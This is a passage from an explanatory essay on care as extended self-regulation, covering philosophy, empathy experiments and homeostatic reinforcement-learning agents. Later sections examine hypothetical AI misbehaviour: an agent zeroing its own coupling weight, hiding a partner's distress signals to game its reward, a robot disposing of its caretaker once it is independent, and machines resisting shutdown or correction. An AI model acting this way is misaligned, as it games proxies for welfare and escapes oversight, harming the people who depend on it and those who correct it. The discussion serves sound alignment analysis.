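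Singer later added a debunking argument that only our partiality is suspect, because evolution explains why we favour kin but does not explain impartial concern. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene similarly asks whether we could be comfortable ignoring distant children if they failed to move us only because our ancestors never met any. Kahane answers that evolution also explains why we care about nearby children, so we could remove the inconsistency either by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. It would be absurd to tell him that, to be consistent, he should count all the grass in the world. Likewise, if evolution discredits care for our own children, extending that care to others only extends the mistake.

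Kahane's reply undermines Singer's debunking argument but not his argument from consistency. A woman who believes that her own child's hunger matters still has to give a reason why a stranger's child's hunger matters less, and having evolved to care less about it is not such a reason.

Defenders of special obligations offer better justifications for them. Bernard Williams thought that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he first checks whether morality permits him to choose his wife. Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is seeing it as a source of reasons that outsiders don't have. Robert Goodin defends special duties on impartial grounds, as a way to divide up the duties everyone has to everyone, much as hospitals assign patients to particular doctors. The Romanian trial of foster care suggests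 that children do better with adults who are committed to them, so even an impartial planner might assign each child to its parents. On Goodin's view, if the parents die or fail, the child becomes everyone else's responsibility.

None of these defences depends on shared genes. An adoptive mother may be no more related to her child than to a stranger, but she owes the child as much as any other mother does. An anonymous sperm donor has a relatedness of one half to his biological children, but most people think he owes them much less. The facts that might justify favouring a child therefore differ from those that explain why parents evolved to do it.

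They also justify less favouritism than parents often show. A father may read bedtime stories only to his own daughter, but he may not bribe an examiner to pass her. Nor does his duty to feed her cancel a starving stranger's claim to be helped. Loyalty to a group has similar limits, whatever oxytocin contributes to it.

### Whether extended self-care is selfish

Even if care for others is a modified form of self-care, a mother who feeds her baby is looking after the baby, not herself. To think otherwise confuses a motive's origin with its object, which is what the motive is directed at. Hearing is not a form of chewing, even though bones of the ear came from the jaw. Churchland described the object of care when she told Carroll that care expands so that "I see to the food and warmth and safety of others".

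A more serious version of the charge is that the mother only wants relief from the distress of hearing her baby cry. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered a similar claim in sermons published in 1726. He argued that people can take pleasure in getting what they want only because they already want something other than the pleasure. A mother is relieved to hear that her child is safe because she wanted the child to be safe. Butler's reply works less well if she just can't bear the noise. We can separate the two motives by asking whether she would choose a drug that left her calm and convinced that her sick child was well, or a cure that she would never know had worked. If she chose the cure, she would want more than relief.

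In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues tested a milder version of this choice. They had 44 women watch a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then asked whether they would take her place. If they refused, some could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others had to keep watching. Anyone who only wanted relief should have left when she could. The team expected the women to feel more empathy for Elaine if they believed that she was like them. Among those free to leave, 91% of the women who believed this offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who believed that she was different. Each group had only 11 women.

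Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people in such experiments feel partly merged with the person they help, so their help may not be selfless. This idea is close to Churchland's "me and mine". But a mother who feels at one with her baby and gives it the last of the food still goes hungry. If that counts as selfish because her "self" now includes the baby, "selfish" has lost the meaning that made it a criticism. She may still have done wrong if she stole the food from another hungry child, even though she wanted none for herself.

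## Artificial agents whose distress includes another's

Homeostatic coupling is hard to test in animals because researchers can't set how strongly a mother rat's distress depends on her pups' distress. In a simulated agent, a programmer can set this coupling weight to any value, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent helps. Such experiments have produced helping in very simple artificial worlds. They can't show that mammals work the same way, and critics can fairly ask how much of the result the programmer built in.

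### Reward as relief

These experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Usually the programmer simply decides what earns a reward, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the state of the agent's body instead. An action earns a reward if it reduces the agent's drive (D), its distance from its set points:

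reward = β(D now − D next)

Here β is a positive constant that only scales the reward. Suppose β is 1, an agent's energy is 4 units below its set point, and its drive equals that distance. A meal worth 3 units reduces the drive from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If the agent ate the same meal with its energy already at the set point, its drive would rise from 0 to 3 and the reward would be −3, a punishment.

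An agent rewarded for relief might seem to have a reason to starve itself first. Keramati and Gutkin proved that it doesn't, as long as it discounts the future, meaning that it values later rewards less than immediate ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the present value of a reward of 1 that arrives one step later. With β equal to 1, all the agent's discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

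where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives low. Seeking reward and staying near the set points are therefore the same goal. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the first and last drives, and an agent could starve for most of its life at no loss if it ate at the end.

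Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but animals that always get a signal before the injection come to warm themselves in advance, and the simulated agents learned to do the same. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes later versions that learned from camera-like images and controlled physical robots.

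### Adding a partner's drive

Nothing in this theory requires the drive to concern only the agent's own body. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave an agent a drive that included a partner's:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

The coupling weight, w, was 0.5 in all their experiments, so the partner's distress counted half as much as the agent's own.

The simplest environment imitates experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys let neighbours take food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, always has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats or receives food. An episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, so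 its length measures how well the possessor keeps both agents fed.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, training each kind 20 times. The first had only its own drive and no information about its partner. The second could observe the partner's energy, but only its own energy affected its drive. The third had the coupled drive but couldn't observe the partner, and the fourth had the coupled drive and could observe the partner.

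Possessors without coupling hardly ever passed food, whether or not they could see that the partner was hungry, and their episodes stayed short. With coupling, episodes lasted much longer in both cases. Coupled possessors that couldn't see the partner's hunger passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

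### When the possessor should share

Yoshida and Man don't report trying other weights, but a one-step calculation, which is not in their paper, shows where sharing should begin. They set an agent's drive at about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a fall from high to low energy raises the drive by about 2.94.

Take a fed possessor with a hungry partner. If the possessor eats, it stays fed and the partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls by 2.94, but the possessor now has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, which adds 0.1 × 2.94 to its own expected drive. Passing is better when

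w × 2.94 > 0.1 × 2.94

or when w is greater than 0.1. If both agents are hungry, passing leaves the possessor hungry for certain. The right-hand side becomes 2.94, and the possessor should pass only when w is greater than 1. The 2.94 cancels in both cases, so the thresholds don't depend on exactly how bad hunger is, provided that it is equally bad for both.

A possessor with a weight of 0.5, which lies between the two thresholds, shares when it is fed and eats first when it is hungry, roughly as we would expect of a considerate person. At 0.05 it would never share, and at 1.5 it would give away food while hungry.

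The same arithmetic helps to explain why possessors that couldn't see their partners were so generous. With a weight of 0.5, a fed possessor should pass food whenever its partner's chance of being hungry exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. Two steps after a meal, that chance is already 19%. The trained agents looked more than one step ahead, so their thresholds may have been somewhat different.

### Agents that have to fetch the food

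In the second environment, the possessor has to travel to help. It moves along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a set point of 0, and the drive is the square of energy's distance from that point. Each agent loses 0.003 of energy per step, each item of food restores 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1. One item of food lasts an agent about 33 steps, and a round trip to feed the partner takes about ten, so the possessor has time to keep both alive.

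In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can collect food, eat it or give it away. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. Random accidents also immobilize agents.

In both environments, coupled agents learned to help, while agents without coupling did not, even when they could observe the partner's energy. In one sequence from the field, an agent collected food, returned to its immobile partner and fed it, and the partner could then move again.

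Even uncoupled agents in the field had a selfish reason to keep a partner alive, because they might need rescuing themselves. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward 500 steps away worth less than 1% of an immediate one. The prospect of being rescued therefore gave the agents almost no incentive to help, so their failure to do so is poor evidence about whether mutual dependence could produce helping.

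### Reading a partner's expressions

In these experiments, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's exact energy level. Animals have to rely on cries, faces and posture, so Yoshida and Man added a version in which agents had expressions. The same small fixed network turned each agent's energy into five numbers that the other agent could see.

The possessor used its own energy and expression to train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and used the estimate to calculate the partner's drive. Possessors that observed their partner received either the raw expression or the decoder's estimate. As a control, Yoshida and Man repeated everything with untrained decoders with random settings.

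The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the five-position environment, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes raw expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
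| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never gets food lasts about 333 steps. Possessors that only observed their partner's need therefore did almost nothing to meet it. With a trained decoder, coupling made survival about six times as long. Adding observation to coupling seems to have helped further, but this is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

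When the decoder was untrained, partners survived three to five times as long as they did with an uncoupled possessor, although coupling the possessor to a meaningless estimate should not have helped them. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and could not explain it. It did not occur in the food-sharing environment, so they suspect that continuous energy levels have something to do with it.

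One possible explanation is that the random decoders still carried some information about the partner's energy. A random network of this kind often produces larger outputs, positive or negative, as its input moves away from zero. Zero was also the set point, and the possessor squared the decoder's output to get the partner's drive, so the sign made no difference. The possessor could then have been coupled to roughly the right quantity, but with a weight that varied by chance from run to run, which would fit the very wide confidence intervals. Researchers could test this by comparing each untrained decoder's output with the partner's true energy.

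### Coupling and Hamilton's rule

A coupled possessor passes food when w times its partner's relief is greater than its own loss. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, rB > C. As *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) explains, inclusive fitness counts the recipient's extra offspring toward the helper's fitness, weighted by relatedness. The coupled drive likewise adds the partner's distress to the possessor's own, weighted by w.

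Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built the rule into the rewards of learning agents. They gave each agent an artificial genotype and a reward equal to its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff, where h is the share of positions at which their genotypes matched. The agents then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. With the added payoff, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting when hb > c. In a population of 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants, agents learned to cooperate with the opponents for whom this held and to defect against the rest. Without the added payoff, they all learned to defect.

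However, h differs from Hamilton's r, which measures sharing beyond the population average. Two random genotypes in this experiment match at half their positions on average, so h is 0.5 between typical strangers, while r is about zero. Rosseau's agents will help such a stranger if the benefit is more than twice the cost, but kin selection wouldn't favour helping it.

More fundamentally, r comes from Hamilton's rule, an ultimate explanation of why behaviour evolves, while w is part of the proximate mechanism that produces behaviour and applies to distress rather than offspring. Even if selection had built coupling into mothers, w needn't be one half. A chill that makes a mother uncomfortable can kill a newborn pup, so selection might favour a mother who gave a degree of cooling in her pup far more weight than a degree in herself.

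### Sanyal's replication

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated the comparison with an agent simple enough that every choice can be traced. The agent doesn't learn. It predicts what its internal state would be after each possible sequence of actions and chooses the sequence with the best score. Distress is how far energy falls below the set point. The agent's total distress is its own plus λ times its partner's, where λ is the coupling weight.

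In a one-step food-sharing task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. Without coupling, the possessor eats the food and ends with 0.79, while the partner ends with 0.19. Sanyal calculated that the possessor switches to passing the food when the coupling strength, λ, reaches about 0.91. With λ at 0.95, it passes the food and ends with 0.54, while the partner ends with 0.44.

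This threshold is much higher than the 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's task, probably because Sanyal's possessor is short of energy itself. The food would raise either agent's energy by about 0.25, and distress rises in proportion to the shortfall, so a meal relieves the hungrier partner no more than it would the possessor. In Yoshida and Man's second environment, drive is the square of the shortfall, so a meal relieves a hungrier agent more. Suppose the possessor is at −0.1 and the partner at −0.5. A meal that adds 0.1 lowers the possessor's drive by 0.01 but the partner's by 0.09, so, leaving aside the effort of delivery, passing it on is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.11. We can therefore infer little about how generous an agent will be from its coupling weight unless we also know the shape of its drive.

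Sanyal's other task takes place in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right and a hazard in the middle. The uncoupled agent fetched the food, ate it and idled while the partner declined. The coupled agent carried the food across and handed it over at step 9. Helping reduced the agent's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. As in the earlier experiments, observing the partner without coupling made no difference. In Yoshida and Man's design, the possessor's episode ended if the partner starved, which may have given the possessor a hidden incentive to help. Sanyal removed this possible incentive by letting the episode continue after the partner's death.

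Sanyal then lesioned the agent. Turning off the coupling stopped it from helping in both tasks. Leaving the coupling on but supplying an incorrect value for the partner's energy had the same effect, so the agent was not just responding to an extra source of distress. The agent still helped after a sham lesion, which changed nothing that mattered. Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds, but the tasks involve no chance and every run came out the same, so they amount to one result per condition.

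Coupling did not always lead to help. Sanyal tested five values of λ from 0 to 1 in the corridor at three levels of metabolic load, which changed how much energy the agents used and how much they got from food. The agent helped at low load at every tested value of λ from 0.25 up, but never at medium or high load. The load changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered. The agent also planned only ten steps ahead, and the delivery took nine, so an agent that planned further ahead might have helped at the higher loads.

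Hungry animals can be less helpful too. In 2023 Macarena Pozo and colleagues reported that mice short of energy were less inclined to free a trapped cagemate, and hunger also makes mice less responsive to pups. Yoshida and Man's formula captures only part of this, because hunger gives the possessor a reason to eat the food itself but doesn't reduce the value it gets from relieving its partner.

A different formula would make helping less rewarding to a hungry agent. Keramati and Gutkin's drive can combine several needs into a single distance, like a straight-line distance on a map, so that a large need makes relieving any other need less rewarding. Suppose the partner's shortfall is 3 and counts as one of the agent's own needs. If the agent has no other needs, reducing the shortfall to 2 lowers its drive by 1. If the agent also has a hunger of 4, its drive falls only from 5 to about 4.47,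 so the same help is about half as rewarding. Yoshida and colleagues speculate that homeostatic models could explain how hunger affects parenting and other social behaviour. This formula is one way they might do so, though it would not explain why hungry virgin mice attack pups.

### Whether the result is built in

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the programmer rewards the agent for helping. The agent's reward is the fall in D. If D is the agent's own drive plus w times its partner's, then the reward is the agent's ordinary reward plus w times its partner's. Yoshida and Man's coupled agent is therefore mathematically identical to one that gets a bonus for its partner's welfare. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, described the coupling as a term in the individual's reward function.

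Researchers have used such bonuses for years. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes agents that valued their partners' rewards as well as their own. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Making even one player value the other's reward could lead both to the better outcome. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) criticizes methods like this because they often don't explain where the extra reward comes from and rely on an innate disposition in the agents.

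The objection is largely right about the food-sharing task. Yoshida and Man's own analysis shows that an uncoupled possessor always does best by eating, so it was certain before any training that its best policy included no sharing. The arithmetic above shows that a weight of 0.5 favours some sharing. Training could show only whether the agents would find the best policy. It is also unsurprising that observation failed without coupling, because information about a partner's hunger is useless to an agent whose rewards don't depend on that hunger.

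Sanyal replies that his agent's coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". The agent scores only its own predicted internal state, with no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress has its effect before scoring, by disturbing the agent's own regulation. Lesions that block this disturbance stop the agent from helping but leave its planner unchanged.

This reply is only partly convincing. The lesions can't settle the question, because removing a welfare bonus would abolish helping too. The score also includes the coupled distress itself, with a weight of −0.4. At a λ of 0.95, each unit of the partner's distress therefore lowers the agent's score by 0.38 by this route alone, much as a welfare term would.

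In Sanyal's coupling, the partner's distress also changes the agent's arousal and its prediction of its own energy, which a simple bonus would not affect. If the partner were out of reach, an agent with only a bonus would ignore it, because nothing the agent did would change the partner's distress. Sanyal's agent might behave differently because its own regulation would be disturbed. Similarly, prairie voles' stress hormones rise when they can't reach a distressed companion.

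The objection weakens any claim that the agents discovered kindness more than it weakens the extension account. On the extension account, natural selection built the link between a mother and her young, so a programmer can reasonably build it into a model. Good self-regulation never led the uncoupled agents to help, which also fits Churchland's view that self-care had to be modified before it could serve others. These experiments do not settle whether a machine could come to care without a designed link, because they gave the uncoupled agents little reason to care.

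### Choosing the weight

In all these models, a person decides how much the partner matters. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) calls this setting "selfishness". At 1 the agent considers only its own reward, and near 0 it considers only what it takes to be the other's. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) replaces relatedness with the importance of another robot's task divided by that of the robot's own. Unlike relatedness, this ratio can be more than 1. When two simulated robots had to swap places, the one with the less important task backed away from its goal and took the longer detour. Butler and Egerstedt assume that someone supplies the importance values.

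This division of labour is reasonable for robots that share a warehouse. It is less satisfactory for a machine that is supposed to care about people, because somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each person's distress and the machine's own.

The agent must also be unable to change the weight. In the earlier example, the fed possessor with a hungry partner and a w of 0.5 has a total drive of about 1.55. Passing the food reduces that to an expected 0.37, but if the possessor could set w to 0, its drive would fall to 0.05. Ceasing to care would therefore reduce its drive more than helping would. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't do this because w was a fixed part of the program, but a machine able to modify its own program might.

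### Reading a different kind of body

The decoder worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. It is reasonable to assume this of two capuchins, but not of a person and a robot. A robot's battery may run low, but the robot doesn't go pale or cry when this happens, so it could learn nothing about a pale or crying person by studying itself.

An agent need not be exactly like another to interpret it. *EMOTE* (2023) describes an agent that interprets another by finding a situation in which it would act the same way itself. If one agent pursues green pellets as the other pursues red ones, it can infer that red pellets are to the other what green ones are to it. But the method works only if the two agents are similar enough to draw such analogies. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* relies on a similar assumption and notes that although many agents may suffer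 similar physical harms, many rewards are particular to one agent or task. A machine could instead learn about people by being told what they need or watching what helps, but it would then have to estimate their distress without using its own body as a guide.

The simulated expressions were also always honest. A cuckoo chick gets extra food by begging like a whole brood, and an agent that responds to others' expressions could be deceived in the same way. The more weight it gave to others, the more it would lose to anyone who exaggerated.

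### Quieting the signal

Even an accurate decoder doesn't ensure that the agent will meet its partner's need. Keramati and Gutkin point out that animals can't wait for digestion to find out whether food was worth eating, so they estimate its value from taste and smell. Saccharin has no calories, but it is rewarding because it tastes as though it will reduce hunger. Thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, even though both met the need. The proof that seeking reward keeps an animal near its set points holds only if the animal's estimates are unbiased.

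A coupled agent that relies on expressions has the same weakness. Its reward is the fall in its estimate of the partner's distress, so making the partner look well fed would earn it as much as feeding the partner. It might cover the partner's face or switch off the sensor that detects crying. It might also be rewarded if the partner died, if the programmer counted an absent partner's distress as zero.

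Yoshida and Man's possessors had no opportunity to do any of this. In the food-sharing task they could only eat or pass, and in the other environments they could not change an expression without changing the energy behind it. Batson's volunteers, by contrast, could walk away from Elaine. A comparable test for machines would let the possessor hide its partner's expression and lose less by doing so than by giving up a meal. Under Yoshida and Man's formula, a possessor that learned to maximise its reward would hide the expression and keep the food.

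A designer could make this harder by checking the partner's energy another way, such as weighing it every hundred steps and penalising the possessor for any loss. The possessor would then have to maintain its partner's weight, which is a better indicator of the partner's welfare than its expression is. But the possessor could still pass the check by giving its partner food that added weight without nourishing it.

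## Whether a machine could come to care without a built-in link

Every helpful agent in the coupling experiments helped because a programmer had made its partner's distress part of its own. Some researchers hope a machine could come to care without such a link. They argue that if a machine had a body that could break, and could die, it would have its own reasons to look after others. A separate hypothesis is that a machine would come to dislike other people's pain as a side effect of learning to avoid its own.

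### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) proposed that a machine in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself, as animals do through homeostasis. They wanted to build such machines from soft materials, partly because a soft skin full of sensors can register a cut or a strain. The state of its body would then give the machine something like feelings and a way to judge its own actions.

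This might explain how a machine could care about itself. To make a robot care about other people, the two men suggested adding an obligatory link between its feelings and those people's feelings. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which amounts to homeostatic coupling.

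Crable also describes how programmers might use a machine's vulnerability. They would give it internal variables that represent its health, and arrange for undesired actions to disturb these variables and good actions to steady them. But somebody has to decide which actions are undesired. If lying to a patient disturbs the variables only because a programmer decided it should, then the programmer's decision protects the patient, and the machine's "health" is only a means of punishing the machine.

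Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, warned that machines which merely recognise and perform emotion will behave like sociopaths. To prevent this, they argued, AI has to be vulnerable as well as fully empathic. The comparison partly undermines their argument, because people with psychopathy get hungry, feel pain and die, yet many of them care little about anybody else. One could reply that their fear and distress are often blunted, so they feel their vulnerability less than other people do. Even so, being vulnerable is clearly not enough to make someone care about others.

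### From mortality to a wider self

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that care can grow out of the conditions of having a body. The paper offers a research framework and reports no new experiments.

The argument starts with vulnerability and mortality. In most simulations, the world can't damage an agent's sensors or its ability to move, and an agent that "dies" starts again. An animal can go blind, break a leg, or enter a state from which it will never recover. To avoid such states for long, it needs a drive to persist.

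In a world full of surprises, the agent can't list every threat in advance, so its best general policy is to keep its options open. The group uses a measure of this called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what it will later sense:

E = max I(A; S)

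Here A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, measured in bits. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each sequence of actions has only one possible outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. A cleaning robot that can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If a broken wheel confines it to two rooms, it has 1 bit. A dead robot has only one possible future, so it has 0 bits.

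Other agents can add to these options or remove them. Suppose a caretaker will unlock another wing whenever the robot asks, so that the robot can reach 16 rooms. The robot's empowerment rises to 4 bits, and it now has a reason to keep the caretaker well. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that living alone may be a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve on it, but a very different, cooperative way of life would.

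In the last step, the agent may come to model a reliable partner as part of itself, and so protect the partner's options along with its own. This is possible because an agent that is part of the world has no fixed boundary around it. It controls its own body imperfectly, and may be able to predict the partner about as well as it predicts its own arm. The group calls this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

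### Gaps in the argument

Being able to die does not by itself give anything a drive to persist. A candle flame can go out, but it does nothing to stay lit. Natural selection gave animals this drive, and a designer would have to give it to a machine.

The idea that the self could widen to include others has a similar gap. A robot might predict its caretaker's movements perfectly and still treat him as a useful part of the building. His options count as the robot's own only if something adds them to the quantity the robot maximises, and a designer's rule that adds them is a built-in link. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani, who is also one of the 2025 group, proposed empowerment as a guide for robots and included the human's empowerment as a separate quantity for the robot to protect.

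Reliability is also an odd basis for care, since it would give a machine more reason to care about a wheelchair than a newborn baby. The group lists eldercare among the jobs for its machines, but a frail man with dementia is unreliable and can do nothing for the robot that washes him. In the extension account, care began with infants, who were equally unpredictable and unhelpful. Selection favored mothers who cared for them because the infants carried their genes, and a machine has no comparable stake in anyone.

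Some evidence suggests that coordination encourages helping. In 2014 Laura Cirelli and colleagues bounced 14-month-old infants to music while an adult facing them bounced either in time or out of time with them. The infants were more likely to hand back things the adult dropped if she had moved in time with them. But infants that age are already starting to help people, so the experiment is better evidence about whom they choose to help than about why they want to help anyone.

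Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite simulated agents whose only aim was to keep the variety of their future actions and states as large as possible. One agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a simulated pet could move around more, but it did this when the pet's states were among those it represented. The designers had therefore already included the pet in the agent's concerns, though not the pet's welfare. Such an agent might do the same for a rolling ball, which has no welfare. The group considers Yoshida and Man's finding that self-regulation alone produced no helping the most relevant to care, and that finding is better evidence for a built-in link than for doing without one.

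### Vulnerable animals that do not care

Almost all animals are vulnerable, mortal and self-regulating, yet most don't look after others. A sea turtle, for example, excretes excess salt through glands beside her eyes and may keep herself alive for decades, but she buries her eggs on a beach and never meets her young.

Turtles don't depend on one another, so the 2025 argument may not apply to them. Animals that do are a better test. Lion-tailed macaques live in groups, but the ones Burkart's team tested ended up giving their groupmates no food. Cleaner fish depend on larger fish, called clients, whose parasites they eat. But they prefer the clients' mucus, and will bite some off if they can get away with it. Redouan Bshary and colleagues found that cleaners show more restraint with predatory clients, which could eat them, than with harmless ones.

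Comparisons between very similar animals are even stronger evidence that vulnerability alone does not produce care. Prairie voles comfort a distressed companion and meadow voles do not, although both species have to find food, keep warm and avoid hawks. Ammari's mice, which lacked a hormone receptor in one type of neuron, were poor carers but just as mortal as other mice. Hunger, which should make an animal's vulnerability more pressing, led virgin female mice to attack pups.

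So vulnerability and self-regulation don't produce care in animals without a more specific mechanism, which evolved through selection in some species but not in others. Dependence may well be one reason it evolved.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that their argument is about agents that plan far ahead and understand how others affect their prospects, and that a vole cannot work out what will keep it alive in ten years. People can do both, but they do not always come to care about those they depend on. Slaveholders in the American South depended on enslaved people for their whole way of life and planned for their own grandchildren, yet they controlled enslaved people with whips, patrols and laws against teaching them to read. The group argues that restricting others often backfires in the long run because it leaves everyone with fewer options. Slavery did leave the South poorer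 in many ways, but it lasted more than two centuries and ended only after a war.

### When the machine no longer needs its partners

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the caretaker will switch the cleaning robot off, which would leave it with no empowerment. Its expected empowerment with him around is 0.9 × 4, or 3.6 bits. Without him it would have 3 bits, so it should keep him well. But if it copies his key, it can reach all 16 rooms by itself. It would then have 4 bits without him and 3.6 with him, so the same drive that made it look after him would give it a reason to get rid of him.

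Roberts's condition for helping a companion has the same limit, since selection favours help only while the helper has a stake in the recipient. But the motive that selection produces can outlast the dependence that favoured it. A woman may go on visiting an old friend who has dementia and no longer recognises her. Her ancestors may have evolved concern for friends because they needed allies, but her concern doesn't depend on whether she still needs this friend. By contrast, a machine that helps people only because it has worked out that it needs them has no motive to help once that need ends. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe helping others as "instrumentally valuable", although they think that others' welfare might also become part of what the agent counts as its own survival.

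A machine might pick up a habit of helping and keep it after helping stopped being useful to it. However, the group wants agents that keep learning throughout their lives, and such an agent would probably unlearn a habit that had started to harm it. Researchers could test this by training two agents in a world where neither could get food without the other, then giving one of them a way to feed itself. If that agent kept feeding its partner long after it could have learned that it gained nothing by doing so, dependence would have produced something like concern.

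This matters most for machines that might become much more capable than people, because they would be the least likely to need us. A mother doesn't care for her infant because she needs it, which is part of the appeal of Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts.

Designers might instead let a form of selection build the motive. In 2011 Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller reported on simulated robots that had evolved for 500 generations in groups of eight. A robot that brought in food could keep the benefit or share it with its group, and sharing evolved when Hamilton's rule predicted it would. Nobody wrote sharing into the robots' controllers, but the experimenters set how closely related the robots were and how much sharing was worth. To evolve machines that cared about people, somebody would have to make sure that the machines that treated people well left the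 most copies. Selection would then produce the link, but people would still have chosen what to select for.

### A machine that wants to survive

Christov-Moore and colleagues warn that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". But they think that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shared some of our priorities.

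They are right that leaving out the drive would not remove the danger. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. But a machine that wanted to survive only to finish a job would lose that reason when the job was done, while one that valued survival for its own sake would always have it. Crable observes that threatening to shut an AI down for bad behaviour might only encourage it to avoid detection, and that risk would be greater if the machine were built to value its own survival.

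The group also expects mortal agents to be cautious about anything they can't undo. Smashing a jar is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid, and an agent that has learned that some changes to its own body are similarly hard to reverse should avoid drastic gambles. This caution would be useful, but it protects only the agent's own options. The robot with the copied key would still be better off killing its caretaker, even though that can't be undone either.

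A machine with real feelings could also be harmed. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 because they might be able to suffer. If vulnerability made a machine care only by making it able to suffer, its designers would also have to justify giving it that ability.

### Empathy as a mistaken prediction

The other hypothesis requires neither mortality nor dependence. A brain has only a few built-in rewards and punishments, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn, but it has to judge a huge range of situations, including many it has never encountered. It therefore learns a reward model, which uses the brain's own description of a situation to predict how good or bad it will be. That description probably uses many of the same concepts for oneself and for others, since it would be wasteful to learn what a burned hand is separately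 for my hand and yours. A reward model that has learned to predict pain from a burned hand may therefore also respond when the hand is yours.

Suppose a girl's brain represents a scene by whether someone has a burn and whether that person is her. If she has only ever seen her own burns, she can predict pain from the burn alone. If her own burn counts as −10, she will react to her brother's first burn as −10 too, just as if she had a coupling weight of 1.

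On this view, empathy could arise without being selected for, and selection only had to strengthen it towards some individuals, such as offspring, and weaken it towards rivals. A machine that learned about the world from human writing might describe our experiences and its own in similar terms, and so come to care about ours to some extent.

The hypothesis predicts more empathy for those who are more like us. In 2019 Aurélien Miralles and colleagues asked about 3,500 people to compare photographs of different organisms, and the participants generally reported more empathy for species more closely related to humans. Bartal's fostered rats fit this prediction less well, because they helped rats of their foster strain and not their own. Perhaps rats learn what counts as "like me" from the animals they grow up with.

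### Why training might remove the mistake

The difficulty is that the girl's prediction is wrong, because her hand doesn't hurt when her brother burns his. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes this objection using the example of chocolate. Seeing someone else eat chocolate might make the brain expect a reward, but the reward doesn't arrive, so the brain should eventually learn to tell watching someone eat chocolate from eating it.

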